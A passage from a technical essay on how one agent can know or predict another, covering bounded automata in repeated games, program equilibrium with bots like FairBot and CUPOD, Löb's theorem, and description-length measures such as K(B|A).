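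Neyman showed in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) that this can change when the players are automata of limited size. In a simple example with the payoffs used earlier, two tit-for-tat players cooperate in all 100 rounds and earn 200 each. A player that defects against tit-for-tat gains 1 in that round but loses 2 in the next, when tit-for-tat defects in return. A player can earn more than 200 only by cooperating for 99 rounds and defecting in the last, which earns 201.

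To defect only in round 100, an automaton has to count the rounds. Its opponent cooperates every time, so it needs a different state for each of the 100 rounds. If it returned to an earlier state, it would repeat the same loop and never defect. If both players have at most 99 states, neither can improve on tit-for-tat. A player with 99 states may know its opponent's whole automaton, including that the opponent will cooperate in round 100, but it can't tell when round 100 has arrived.

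Neyman's theorem also covers larger automata. For any whole number c, if the number of rounds T is large enough and both size limits are between T¹ᐟᶜ and Tᶜ, there is an equilibrium in which the average payoff is within 1/c of the payoff for full cooperation. The players choose their automata at random in this equilibrium. Some of the permitted automata have far more than T states and could count to the last round, so the simple argument about counting doesn't explain the whole result. But Neyman notes that if both limits are at least a certain exponential function of T, they no longer matter and the players defect throughout.

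## Reading the other agent's source code, 2004 to 2022

The automata in repeated games had to infer their opponent's strategy from its moves. In a program game, each player receives the other's code before the only round, but still has to work out which move that code will produce.

Game theorists had already considered this setting in the 1980s. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues recount in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that Binmore suggested in 1987 that two machines could exchange their Gödel numbers, whole numbers that encode the text of their programs, before playing. Binmore still thought it irrational to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988 each described a program that cooperates with its own copy and never cooperates with an opponent that defects. Howard wrote his in the programming language BASIC, and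 McAfee wrote his as a formula in the mathematics of computable functions.

### Matching the text

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, used the same idea to build a general theory. He started from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. His program for the Prisoner's Dilemma treats the opponent only as a file:

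```
def cliquebot(opponent):
    if opponent == code_of(cliquebot):
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

Later writers named this program CliqueBot. Two copies cooperate and earn 2 each. If one player submits any other program, CliqueBot defects and that player earns at most 1, so neither player can gain by switching. Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium.

He also proved that, in any game, text matching lets the players reach any expected payoffs that some combination of strategies produces, as long as each player gets at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to hold its payoff down. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, player 1 could always cooperate while player 2 cooperates half the time, which gives them expected payoffs of 1 and 2.5. Both submit the same text, which contains both roles and an instruction to defect if the texts differ. Player 1 has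 no reason to submit anything else, because player 2 would then defect and player 1 would still get at most 1.

CliqueBot doesn't need to know anything about what the opponent's code does. If we replaced the line that returns C with HashBot's loop, two copies of the modified program would immediately find that their source code matched. This would imply that they will make the same move, but neither could determine which move until it had computed for 11.6 days.

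Text matching can also fail when the two policies are effectively the same. If someone adds a comment to one copy of CliqueBot or renames a variable, both copies defect and earn 1 each. The same happens if one player writes the program in C++ and the other in Python. A designer could add a list of acceptable texts, but it would cover only the opponents the designer had thought of.

### Why the code does not give the policy

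The obvious repair, cooperating with any program that has the right policy however it is written, is impossible in general. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953. For any property of what a program computes, such as "it cooperates with everyone", no method can tell for every program whether it has the property, unless all programs have it or none do.

The reason is that such a method would also solve a problem that Alan Turing had proved unsolvable in 1936, which is to tell for every program whether it ever stops. Take any program P and use it to build a player:

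```
def patient(opponent):
    run P for len(opponent) steps
    if P has stopped:
        return "D"
    return "C"
```

This player always returns a move. If P stops after a million steps, the player defects against every opponent whose code has at least a million characters. If P never stops, the player cooperates with everyone. So anyone who could always tell whether a player cooperates with everyone could also tell whether P ever stops.

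Knowing an agent's code is therefore not, in general, enough to work out its policy. Making the agent that reads the code larger doesn't remove the problem. For any given length, there is a finite table of correct answers for all programs up to that length, but no general method can produce the table for every length.

The theorem doesn't rule out learning about a particular program's policy. Anyone who reads HashBot's code, for example, can see that its policy is constant. The theorem also doesn't rule out finding a program's action against a single opponent. An agent can learn what `patient` will do against a 500-character opponent by running P for 500 steps. In one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player only needs to know the action against one opponent.

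### FairBot

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied programs that try to prove what their opponent will do. The simplest is FairBot:

```
def fairbot(opponent):
    if provable("opponent cooperates with fairbot"):
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

FairBot looks for proofs in Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. PA can express statements about programs because a number can encode a program's text. If PA is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. The proof criterion then passes the error test, because an agent could have a systematically wrong model of its opponent only if PA proved false statements.

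FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates and defects against one that always defects. Its behavior against another version of itself is harder to work out. Each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, so each proof seems to depend on the other. If neither program finds a proof, both defect, and that outcome looks consistent.

Both agents cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed. His proof uses Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955. It states that if PA proves □X → X, where □X means "PA proves X", then PA proves X. In words, if PA can prove that X is true whenever PA proves X, then it can prove X.

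Although we trust PA's proofs, PA cannot prove □X → X for every X if it is consistent. If it proved "if PA proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1.

Suppose two programmers write FairBot differently. Let A be the statement "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B the statement "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". PA can prove each of the first four lines below.

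1. □A → B, and □B → A. If PA proves that FairBot 1 cooperates, FairBot 2 finds the proof and cooperates, and the reverse also holds. This comes directly from the two programs' code.
2. (□A and □B) → (A and B). This combines the two halves of line 1.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). A proof that both cooperate contains a proof about each.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B). This follows from lines 2 and 3.
5. Line 4 has the form □X → X, where X is "A and B". By Löb's theorem, PA proves A and B.

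Each FairBot therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

The argument relies mainly on Löb's theorem, whose proof shows why the two programs don't wait for each other forever. Let X again be "both cooperate". Gödel's method lets us construct a sentence L that amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then X", so L is equivalent to □L → X.

1. Suppose PA proves L. Then PA proves □L → X, because that is equivalent to L. PA also proves □L, because it can check its own proof of L. Together these give a proof of X. So □L → □X.
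2. Line 4 above states that □X → X. So □L → X.
3. But □L → X is equivalent to L, so we have now proved L.
4. Since L is provable, step 2 gives X.

The argument never has to build a proof about a proof about a proof, because L refers to itself.

The two FairBots may differ in text, length and programming language. The argument uses only the fact that each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will. If each ran the other's program in the simplest way, they would start an endless chain of programs running each other. Each FairBot knows what the other will do without running its program, so the proof criterion allows mutual knowledge.

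The two programs cooperate only because they look for this proof, but their code fixes the outcome before either starts searching, and a third person who read both programs could write out the same proof. In that sense, the programs prove something that was already settled, just as a predictor finds out something that was true anyway.

### Searches with a budget

The FairBot above can search through infinitely many proofs, so it couldn't run on a real computer. A bounded version, FairBot(k), searches only proofs of up to k characters. Andrew Critch proved in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that this version also cooperates with a copy of itself if k is large enough.

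His theorem concerns a statement p(k) about a number k, such as "FairBot(k) cooperates with FairBot(k)". Suppose the proof system can prove, for every k, that p(k) is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) characters. If the limit f(k) grows fast enough with k, then p(k) is true for every k above some threshold, and the system can prove this.

Within its length limit, f(k), the proof must include the number k, which takes about log₂ k characters, or 30 when k is a billion. It must also show that certain shorter proofs exist by spelling out the steps that check them. Critch expects that, in practical systems, writing out these checks takes at most a constant multiple of the length of the proof being checked. In that case, it is enough for f(k) to eventually exceed every fixed multiple of log k. FairBot(k) has a limit of k characters, which grows far faster than log k.

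Most people guess that the search will fail, because they imagine an endless chain of proofs about proofs that would exceed any budget. Critch and his coauthors asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty a version of the question, and around 95 per cent predicted defection.

The budgets don't have to be equal. Critch also considered agents that search for longer proofs when the opponent's code is longer. Two such agents cooperate whenever both their budgets are above some threshold. If checking a proof adds only a constant factor, an allowance slightly above 6ℓ² characters is enough for an opponent with ℓ characters of code, or about six million characters for 1,000 characters of code.

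One agent's budget could therefore be just above r and the other's a billion times larger, and each would still prove that the other cooperates. The agent with the smaller budget doesn't have to repeat the other's search, because a short proof can show that the search will succeed. This is a counterexample to any criterion under which A needs a larger budget than B to know what B will do, though unequal proof budgets have other effects in Newcomb's problem.

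The length of a proof also doesn't determine how long it takes to find. A search that tries every string in alphabetical order, using 100 different characters, must try more than 10²⁰ strings to cover those of up to ten characters. But if both programs tried the proof of their cooperation first, they would finish in a fraction of a second. So an agent with little computing time may succeed because its designer put the right proof near the start of its search, while a much faster agent is still searching.

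### Two agents with opposite defaults

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) compares two mirror-image agents. DUPOC(k) ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation") is another name for FairBot(k). CUPOD(k) ("Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection") searches for a proof that the opponent will defect, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates.

Against an opponent that always defects, CUPOD(10) cooperates and earns nothing. It would defect if it found a proof that the opponent defects, but no proof of even this trivial fact fits into ten characters. CUPOD(10⁹) allows proofs of up to a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages of text, so it finds one and defects.

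With a large k, two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other and two copies of CUPOD defect, even though CUPOD seems friendlier because it cooperates by default. CUPOD never defects against an opponent that cooperates with it, while DUPOC never cooperates with one that defects. If a short proof existed that two CUPODs defect, both would find it and defect, so by the bounded version of Löb's theorem they do defect. The same argument, applied to proofs of cooperation, shows that two DUPOCs cooperate.

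These results also hold when the agents can't be certain of each other's moves. Critch and colleagues describe a randomized version of DUPOC that tries to prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q and, if it succeeds, cooperates with probability q itself. For large k and q = 0.95, two copies both cooperate at least 90 per cent of the time.

Critch and colleagues could not determine what happens when DUPOC plays CUPOD, though they guessed that DUPOC would defect and CUPOD would cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues have since proved this for every k in a particular proof system, a version of PA that treats the symbols C and D in exactly the same way. If we swap C and D throughout any proof in this system, we get another valid proof of the same length. The swap also turns DUPOC into CUPOD and CUPOD into DUPOC, so the two must make opposite moves. DUPOC never cooperates with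 a defector, which leaves only one possibility. With the row player's move first, the outcomes for large k are:

| | DUPOC(k) | CUPOD(k) |
|---|---|---|
| DUPOC(k) | C, C | D, C |
| CUPOD(k) | C, D | D, D |

When CUPOD plays DUPOC, CUPOD cooperates and DUPOC defects, but neither finds a proof of what the other does. Each has the other's complete code and the same budget as in the matches against its own copy, where both searches succeed. Equal budgets therefore neither guarantee mutual knowledge nor rule it out.

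Such agents are easy to misjudge. One of them defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch and colleagues set its match against a program that always cooperates as an easy exercise, and answered that both cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues showed that this is wrong. Since the opponent never defects, the statement amounts to "I will not cooperate". A proof that the agent will defect would therefore make it defect, so by Löb's theorem it defects.

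### Dependence on the proof system

What an agent can prove depends on its axioms as well as its budget. FairBot defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects, because no proof that DefectBot cooperates exists. But PA can't prove that FairBot defects here, however large the budget. To do so, PA would have to prove that it contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so PA would be proving its own consistency, and Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot do that.

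Barasz and colleagues needed this fact for an agent called PrudentBot, which improves on FairBot by defecting against programs that cooperate with everyone. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against DefectBot. It looks for the first proof in PA and the second in PA+1, a stronger system that adds the axiom that PA is consistent. With this extra axiom, PrudentBot can prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, and it cooperates with FairBot. If it looked for both proofs in PA, it could not cooperate even with a copy of itself.

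Two FairBots can also cooperate when they use different proof systems, as long as the systems share a part strong enough for the argument from Löb's theorem. Barasz and colleagues give an example in which the FairBots cooperate even though one system has an axiom that PA is consistent and the other has an axiom that PA is inconsistent.

But the FairBot that assumes PA is inconsistent would do badly against some other opponents. One such opponent has an unlimited search and cooperates only if PA proves 0 = 1. If PA is consistent, this opponent always defects, but the FairBot would "prove" that the opponent cooperates, then cooperate itself and earn nothing. A proof therefore gives knowledge only if the system is right about the matter in question, and the agent can't establish this just by finding more proofs in the same system.

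Löb's theorem also fails in some logics that one might give an agent. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) develops such logics, and leaves open whether agents that use them would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### True but unproved within the budget

Sometimes a fact is provable, but every proof is too long for the agent to find. If HashBot cooperates, the obvious proof that it does goes through all 10¹⁵ hashes. A FairBot with a budget of a billion characters would presumably find no proof and defect, even though it has HashBot's entire code and HashBot will cooperate. The proof criterion passes the budget test here, because under it the FairBot knows that HashBot's policy is constant but doesn't know its move.

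A program can also make a fact about itself hard to prove. Duclaux and colleagues describe AntiBot, which searches for a proof, up to k characters long, that it defects against a copy of itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If such a proof existed, AntiBot would cooperate and the proof would be wrong. So in a sound system no such proof exists and AntiBot defects, which makes the statement true but unprovable in k characters or fewer. Like the box with two lights, AntiBot does the opposite of a prediction about it, but it has to find that prediction itself instead of receiving it.

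The example shows that proving a search has failed may require a proof longer than the search's own limit. This can matter even for a program that a person can easily understand. Duclaux and colleagues' CupodTrollBot(k) cooperates with every program except CUPOD(k), which it recognises by searching for a proof of up to k characters that the opponent's text is identical to CUPOD(k)'s. Against DUPOC(k) it finds no such proof, so it cooperates.

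DUPOC(k) will cooperate only if it can prove, within k characters, that this search of up to k characters fails. Nobody knows whether it can. Duclaux and colleagues showed that if it can, the proof system can also prove, in about k characters, that it contains no contradiction of up to about k characters, and whether such a short proof exists is an open problem in logic. If CupodTrollBot had compared the two texts character by character, its policy would have been the same, and DUPOC with a large k could have proved that CupodTrollBot cooperates by going through the comparison.

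A larger budget does help with facts of this kind. Only finitely many strings have up to k characters, for any fixed k, so an agent with a vastly larger budget could check them all and prove that CupodTrollBot's search fails. The FairBots didn't need this advantage over each other, because each only had to prove that the other's search would succeed.

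## Description length as a measure of knowledge, from 2006

Players in a program game have each other's complete code, and their budgets limit what they can work out from it. Description length, K, ignores those budgets and measures only how many bits it takes to write an agent down. It suggests two possible criteria for when A knows B. The first requires K(A) to be at least K(B). The second requires K(B|A), the number of bits it takes to produce B from A, to be small.

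### Comparing K(A) with K(B)

The clearest results on comparing description lengths are about predicting sequences of 0s and 1s, the problem Legg studied in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). A predictor is a program that receives the sequence so far and always returns a guess at the next bit, with no limit on time or memory. It learns a sequence if all its guesses are right from some point on, even if nobody can tell when it has reached that point. An agent that ignores its opponent and plays a fixed series of moves produces such a sequence.

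No predictor can learn every sequence that a program can produce. For any predictor, we can write an agent that runs it and plays the opposite of its guess:

```
def contrary(history):
    return 1 - predictor(history)
```

The predictor is wrong in every round against an agent that works like Scriven's avoider and has enough time to finish the predictor's calculation. The agent's code is the predictor's code plus a short instruction, so its description length is at most a constant larger than the predictor's.

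A predictor that can learn every sequence with a description length of up to n must therefore have a description length of about n or more. If it were much shorter, the contrary agent would also be shorter than n, and the predictor would fail against it.

Legg showed that about n bits are also enough. The predictor's code includes a count of the programs of up to n bits that produce infinite sequences. Storing this count takes about 1,021 bits when n is 1,000. The predictor runs all programs of up to n bits until that many have produced enough output, then bases its prediction on one whose output matches the sequence so far.

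Legg also constructed, for every n, a single sequence that no predictor shorter than n can learn, although the sequence's own description length is only slightly above n.

1. It runs all the predictors shorter than n and counts the errors that each has made.
2. In every round, it finds the predictor with the fewest errors and plays the opposite of that predictor's guess.

If one of the predictors made only ten errors in total, the predictor with the fewest errors would never have more than ten, so every round would add an error to a predictor with ten or fewer. This can't continue forever with a finite number of predictors, so all of them must make infinitely many errors.

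But an agent can be very complex and still easy to predict. Consider an agent that plays a random string of a million bits over and over. Its description length is about a million bits. A short program can learn to predict it by finding the shortest block that, when repeated, produces the moves so far, and predicting that the repetition will continue. This program is wrong about half a million times during the first pass through the string, but almost never afterwards. Legg used repeated random strings to show that a predictor of fixed size can learn sequences of any complexity. Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, makes a similar point about measuring the difficulty of tests, which is that a long repeating pattern may require only enough memory to store it.

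A program can predict an agent much more complex than itself, even if we count the program's memory. Suppose an agent always cooperates and has a million random bits in a comment in its code. The code has a K of about a million, but a one-line program with no memory can predict every move. The previous program does need memory, which contains the million bits after it has seen them, so one could argue that the program and its memory together are as complex as the agent. (An automaton would need extra states to store the bits.)

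Like a large number of states, a large K(A) doesn't guarantee success, because the extra bits may be in a comment that doesn't affect the guesses.

A short program can even do well against a complex opponent by luck. *Game Derandomization* (Epstein, 2024) gives an example in which a blindfolded hero has to find the room in a labyrinth that leads outside. In each room he names a number, and a minotaur takes him through the door with that number. The minotaur can renumber the doors in response to everything the hero has done. If the hero names numbers at random for long enough, his chance of ending in the goal room is roughly proportional to d/c, where d is the number of doors in the goal room and c is the number of corridors in the labyrinth.

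Epstein proved that a hero can also end there by following a fixed plan of about log₂(c/d) bits, ignoring terms that are small except in exotic cases. With 1,000 corridors and four doors, the plan is about 8 bits long, even if the minotaur's rule takes a million bits to describe. The theorem shows that a successful plan exists, but a hero who happened to follow it would not know the minotaur's rule as a result.

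Comparing K(A) with K(B) gives a correct condition when A must be able to learn every agent up to a certain length, but it doesn't determine whether A can predict one particular agent.

### Long programs and long computations

Legg also found that his hard sequences take enormous time to compute, because a single short predictor learns every sequence for which some program can produce the first n bits in fewer than 2ⁿ steps for all large n. In round n, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and predicts the next bit with the first program whose output matches the sequence so far.

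An agent can escape this predictor only if every program for its sequence takes at least 2ⁿ steps for infinitely many n. When n is 100, a computer performing a billion steps per second would need about 3,000 times the age of the universe to take that many steps. Legg notes that the limit could be much higher, for example 2 to the power of 2ⁿ. So a short predictor with unlimited time is enough for any agent that we could realistically run for long.

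With limited time, a short agent can be very hard to predict. Consider RoundBot, a version of HashBot for repeated games that starts from the number of the round:

```
def roundbot(opponent, n):
    x = n
    for i in range(10**15):
        x = h(x)
    return x % 2
```

RoundBot's code is about 400 bits long, like HashBot's, but its moves look like coin tosses. Legg's predictor would learn them eventually, but it wouldn't try RoundBot's code until about round 400, when it would have to run more than 10¹²⁰ programs. An opponent with an hour for each round would presumably be right only half the time, however long the game lasted.

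The result about learning every agent up to a given complexity still holds if the measure also counts time or memory. Legg points out that the proof requires only that reversing one bit adds little to the measured complexity.

There is also a limit on what anyone can prove about powerful predictors. Legg showed that for any consistent system of axioms there is a number m such that, for every n above m, the system cannot prove of any particular predictor that it learns all sequences of description length up to n. If it could, a short program could search for such a proof and output the predictor, which would then have a short description, and we have already seen that it can't have one. Legg estimates that m is around 1,000 for reasonable choices of axioms and programming language.

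### Measuring what A lacks

K(A) and K(B) can be equal even if the two programs have nothing in common. A natural fix is to say that A knows B if K(B|A) is at most c bits, for some small number c. If A contains all of B's code except a random 1,000-bit password, K(B|A) is about 1,000 bits, and it drops close to zero if A contains the password too.

Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, uses a weaker condition. A regulator R contains a model of the world W that it controls if K(W|R) is smaller than K(W), ignoring small terms. The difference, K(W) − K(W|R), is the amount of information that R and W share.

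Ruffini connects this to how well the regulator R works. Suppose the output of the world W takes 100 fewer bits to describe with R than without it, and each extra bit in a program halves its prior probability. Given the regulated output, the probability of any particular W and R that share only 80 bits is then at most a constant times 2⁻²⁰ (about one in a million). Successful control is therefore evidence that R and W share information.

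But this definition is too broad for our purposes because it counts any saving in description length. Two unrelated agents that use the same library of standard functions would each count as containing a model of the other. Requiring K(B|A) to be at most c bits would exclude them, as long as the rest of B's code takes more than c bits to describe.

Epstein and Betke (2011), in *An Information Theoretic Representation of Agent Dynamics as Set Intersections*, instead measure what A learns about B from playing. They represent each player by the set of all game records the player could produce. The games that A and B can play together are the records in both sets. The "amount of knowledge" A receives about B is the description length of this overlap, given A.

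In one example from 2006, the chess player Anatoly learns almost nothing from Bob, who only moves his knight back and forth, while Bob learns a lot from Anatoly. The 2006 measure is high when the games contain much that A could not already have described, whereas K(B|A) measures the information about B that A still lacks.

Epstein and Betke also proved that a single game is nearly enough for A to construct a player that could have played B's side of it. The number of extra bits needed grows only with the logarithms of K(B|A) and of the length of the game record. But the constructed player only has to be consistent with that game, so it may play quite differently from B in others.

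### The cost of learning B

The best argument for using K(B|A) is that it limits how many mistakes a learner who starts with A will make when predicting B. Suppose B has two possible moves, does not choose at random, and plays many rounds. The learner can use a method called weighted majority:

1. Give each possible opponent X a weight of 2 to the power of −K(X|A). In the standard version of K, where no program is the beginning of another, these weights add up to at most 1.
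2. In every round, exclude any opponent that would have made a different move in an earlier round. Predict the move with the most weight behind it among those that remain.
3. After a mistake, at least half the remaining weight was on the wrong move, so the learner excludes it.
4. After M mistakes, the remaining weight is therefore at most 2⁻ᴹ. The learner never excludes B, so the remaining weight is also at least 2 to the power of −K(B|A).

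M is therefore at most K(B|A). If A lacks 100 bits about B, the learner makes at most 100 mistakes, even in a billion rounds. Ruffini cites a similar bound for probabilistic predictions. A weighted mixture of models needs at most −log₂ w more bits to encode the data than the best model, where w is the best model's weight.

K(B|A) has a practical meaning because the learner makes at most one mistake for each bit of B's description that A lacks. But the bound covers a whole series of moves, so a guarantee of at most 100 mistakes is useless in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

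The learner also can't be an ordinary program, because it would have to run every possible opponent, including those that never return a move. Legg's contrary agent shows that no program can guarantee the bound when it is the learner and A is its own code. Let A be any predictor that a computer can run, and let B be the contrary agent for A. B consists of A's code and one more instruction, so K(B|A) is only a few bits, yet A predicts B wrongly in every round.

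### Information that A does not use

A small K(B|A) is not enough to predict a move. An opponent that has HashBot's code but only an hour to decide still has to guess. In a repeated game, the opponent makes at most one mistake, because HashBot's move never changes. K(B|A) is also near zero against RoundBot, but the opponent keeps making mistakes.

Applying the measure to B's move itself doesn't work either. One very short program prints C and another prints D, and one of them must produce B's move. The conditional description length of the move is therefore tiny for every A, including an A that doesn't know which program is right. The criterion fails the object test for a single action because it can't distinguish an agent that knows the action from one that doesn't.

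An agent may also store information that never affects what it does. Suppose A always defects and has B's full code in a comment. K(B|A) is a few bits, because a short program can copy out the comment. If we deleted the comment, K(B|A) would rise to about K(B), but A would still always defect.

In a program game, K(B|A) depends on whether A's input counts as part of A. If it does, K(B|A) is near zero for every pair of players, since each receives the other's code. This is true even of DUPOC and CUPOD, which can't prove what the other will do. If the input doesn't count, K(B|A) may be thousands of bits for two FairBots written by different programmers, although each can prove that the other will cooperate.

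Encryption makes the difference between having information and being able to use it even larger. Suppose A contains B's code in encrypted form, but not the 256-bit key. K(B|A) is at most about 256 bits plus the length of the decryption program. A might have to try up to 2²⁵⁶ keys to read the code. (Some definitions of knowledge as an ability require a machine to be able to extract what it knows efficiently.)

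Conditional description length handles one difficult case correctly. If A is a very short program that lists all possible programs in alphabetical order, B's code will eventually appear in its output. But this doesn't make K(B|A) small, because specifying B's position in the list generally takes about as many bits as describing B directly.

### Models that are wrong in a simple way

The agent in the error test runs B's code and then reverses the answer, so all its predictions are wrong. But we can recover B's code by deleting the reversal, so K(B|A) is only a few bits.

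A much better model can have a far higher K(B|A). Suppose a model predicts B correctly in 99 per cent of a million situations, and its 10,000 errors occur at random places. To correct it, we have to specify where those errors are. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give a formula for the description length of such a random pattern. If a share p of n entries are errors, it takes about n × H(p) bits, where

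H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

For p = 0.01 and n = 1,000,000, this is about 81,000 bits.

| A's model of B | Correct predictions | Bits to correct the model |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 100% | close to 0 |
| Copy with every move reversed | 0% | a few |
| Copy with errors in 1% of a million situations | 99% | about 81,000 |

A predictor in Newcomb's problem that used the reversed model would put the million in the second box only for people who took both boxes. If it used the model that is right 99 per cent of the time, it would nearly always make the right choice about whether to fill the box. Yet K(B|A) ranks the reversed model far above the more accurate one, so the measure fails the error test.

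K(B|A) measures how much information it would take to correct A, which can be very little even when A is wrong about everything. The reversed model, for example, contains all the information about B, and the mistake bound implies that a learner would discover the reversal after a few mistakes. But an agent that never compares its model with B's moves will continue to be wrong.

### Exact copies

If B is an exact copy of A, then K(B|A) is close to zero, since a short program can output B by repeating its input. K(A|A) is therefore close to zero for every agent, so by this criterion every agent knows itself. This includes HashBot, even though its code doesn't read its own text or predict its own move.

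The replicas that Lewis used as predictors don't need to know anything about the original either. He allowed a replica to be an atom-for-atom duplicate of a person, a pattern of bits in a computer, or beads on an abacus.

Lewis also mentions Nozick's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players are twins. If each twin is certain that the other will decide in exactly the same way, each knows that their moves will match but can't yet tell what the other will do, because neither has decided.

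*Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory* considers two copies of an agent that both know the whole setup. It proposes treating each agent's policy as unknown to that agent, because an agent that knew its own policy could do the opposite of what it had concluded about itself (the problem of the contrary agent). An agent that doesn't know its policy can still learn something useful about how the two agents' actions are related from the fact that their code is identical. The author calls this part of the argument "hand-wavy" and admits that it isn't clear why the agents should care about their code when only their behaviour affects the outcome.

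Two agents can also have the same policy without being copies. The same essay mentions agents that evolved the same function separately. K(B|A) could then be large even if each agent's behaviour perfectly predicts the other's. We could reduce it by asking for the shortest program with B's policy instead of B's exact code, but Rice's theorem implies that no general method could check whether a given program has that policy.

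Poor replicas are also a problem, because they can be accurate enough for Newcomb's problem to arise and still save almost no information. An accuracy just over 50.05 per cent is enough. If a replica agrees with a person that often over a million choices that otherwise look random, then by the formula for H(p), having the replica's choices shortens the description of the person's choices by less than one bit.

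### The additive constant and uncomputability

The value of K depends on the programming language. Grünwald and Vitányi explain that changing the language can change K by at most a constant, which is the same whatever we are describing. If x has a short description in Java, a LISP program can produce x by including a Java compiler and that description. The constant is therefore at most the length of the compiler.

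A fixed constant is negligible only for long enough strings. HashBot is only about 400 bits long, while even a small compiler of 10 kilobytes is 80,000 bits. We could also design a language with a one-character command that prints HashBot. K(HashBot|A) would then be tiny for every A, so every agent would count as knowing HashBot.

Grünwald and Vitányi conclude that a statement giving K an exact value for a particular string is "not very meaningful". The rule that K(B|A) must be at most c bits has the same problem, because it is precise only after we choose a language, and there is no obvious choice. The rule is more meaningful for a family of agents of increasing size, where we can ask whether K(B|A) stays below a fixed limit.

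Another difficulty is that no program can compute K for every string. If one could, we could use it to search for the first string with a K above one million and print that string. The search program would be much shorter than a million bits, so the string would have a K below one million after all.

We can approximate K from above by searching for shorter and shorter programs, but the search is extremely slow, and in general nobody can tell whether a shorter program exists. Grünwald and Vitányi quote a description of this situation: "You know, but you do not know you know". An agent therefore can't always find out whether it meets the criterion for knowing another agent.

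In practice, one can use a compression program such as gzip and count the bits in the compressed file. This often works well, but it can miss simple patterns. The first million binary digits of π have a short description, but gzip would not find it.

### Adding a time limit

A limit on running time removes some of these problems. One version counts only programs that produce B from A within t steps. Another, which Leonid Levin introduced, adds the logarithm of the number of steps to the program's length. Both are computable for finite strings, because we can try all short programs for a limited time.

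Epstein defined a measure of this kind for players in games and reported finding no earlier results on the subject. The measure limits both the time needed to write out a player's program and the time the program takes to run.

Limiting computing time makes the measure work better for RoundBot. Suppose we want to describe RoundBot's moves in the first 1,000 rounds to an agent that already has its code. With unlimited time, the agent needs only a few bits. With an hour of computing, it can't finish even one chain of hashes. If the hash function has no shortcuts, the shortest description the agent can use is then presumably about 1,000 bits, as long as the list of moves itself. The time-limited measure correctly reflects that RoundBot's code is of little use to this agent.

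But the other problems remain even with a time limit. Undoing a reversal and copying code from a comment take hardly any time, and a program that prints a single move is short and fast. So a time limit can make the criterion pass the budget test for a series of moves, but it doesn't help with the error test. The result also still depends on the programming language.

### When A knows B but B does not know A

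Conditional description length has a precise connection with comparing K(A) and K(B). It comes from a theorem called symmetry of information, which Hu, Manor and Oliveira (2026) discuss in *Failure of Symmetry of Information for Randomized Computations*. Let K(A, B) be the length of the shortest program that outputs both A and B. We can describe the pair by describing A and then what it lacks about B, or by starting with B. The theorem states that both ways are nearly as short as possible:

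K(A, B) ≈ K(A) + K(B|A)

K(A, B) ≈ K(B) + K(A|B)

Here ≈ allows an error of at most a constant times log n, where n is the length of the two agents' code in bits. Subtracting one line from the other gives:

K(B|A) − K(A|B) ≈ K(B) − K(A)

The difference between what the agents lack about each other is therefore the difference between their description lengths. For example, ignoring the small error:

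| K(A) | K(B) | Bits A lacks about B | Bits B lacks about A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,000 | 0 | 6,000 |
| 10,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 7,000 |

If A contains almost all the information in B, but B lacks 6,000 bits of the information in A, then A must be about 6,000 bits more complex. So if knowing B means having a small K(B|A), it is a theorem that one-sided knowledge requires greater complexity. The second row shows that greater complexity isn't enough for A to know B, because A can be more complex than B and share nothing with it. The third row shows that, under this definition, two agents of about equal complexity can know each other.

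This theorem has the same weaknesses as the definition. It applies to an agent that keeps B's code in an unused comment or reverses all of B's moves. It doesn't apply to a short program that correctly predicts an agent whose code includes a million random bits in a comment, because the short program lacks most of that code.

The theorem also relies on unlimited computation. The usual proof uses an exhaustive search, and Hu and colleagues explain that it doesn't appear to work with time limits. Earlier work had shown that symmetry fails for Levin's measure. Hu and colleagues proved that it also fails for a randomized version, in which a program only has to produce the right output with probability at least two thirds. For any constant c, there are infinitely many lengths n at which some pair of strings violates the equation by more than (log n)ᶜ.

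For some measures with time limits, whether symmetry fails is closely connected to whether one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. Multiplying two large primes is a standard candidate.

Suppose A's and B's programs are identical except that A's code contains two random 1,000-bit primes and B's contains only their product. A can produce B's code by multiplying the primes. With unlimited time, B can also produce A's code by factoring the product, so K(B|A) and K(A|B) are both small and K(A) is about equal to K(B).

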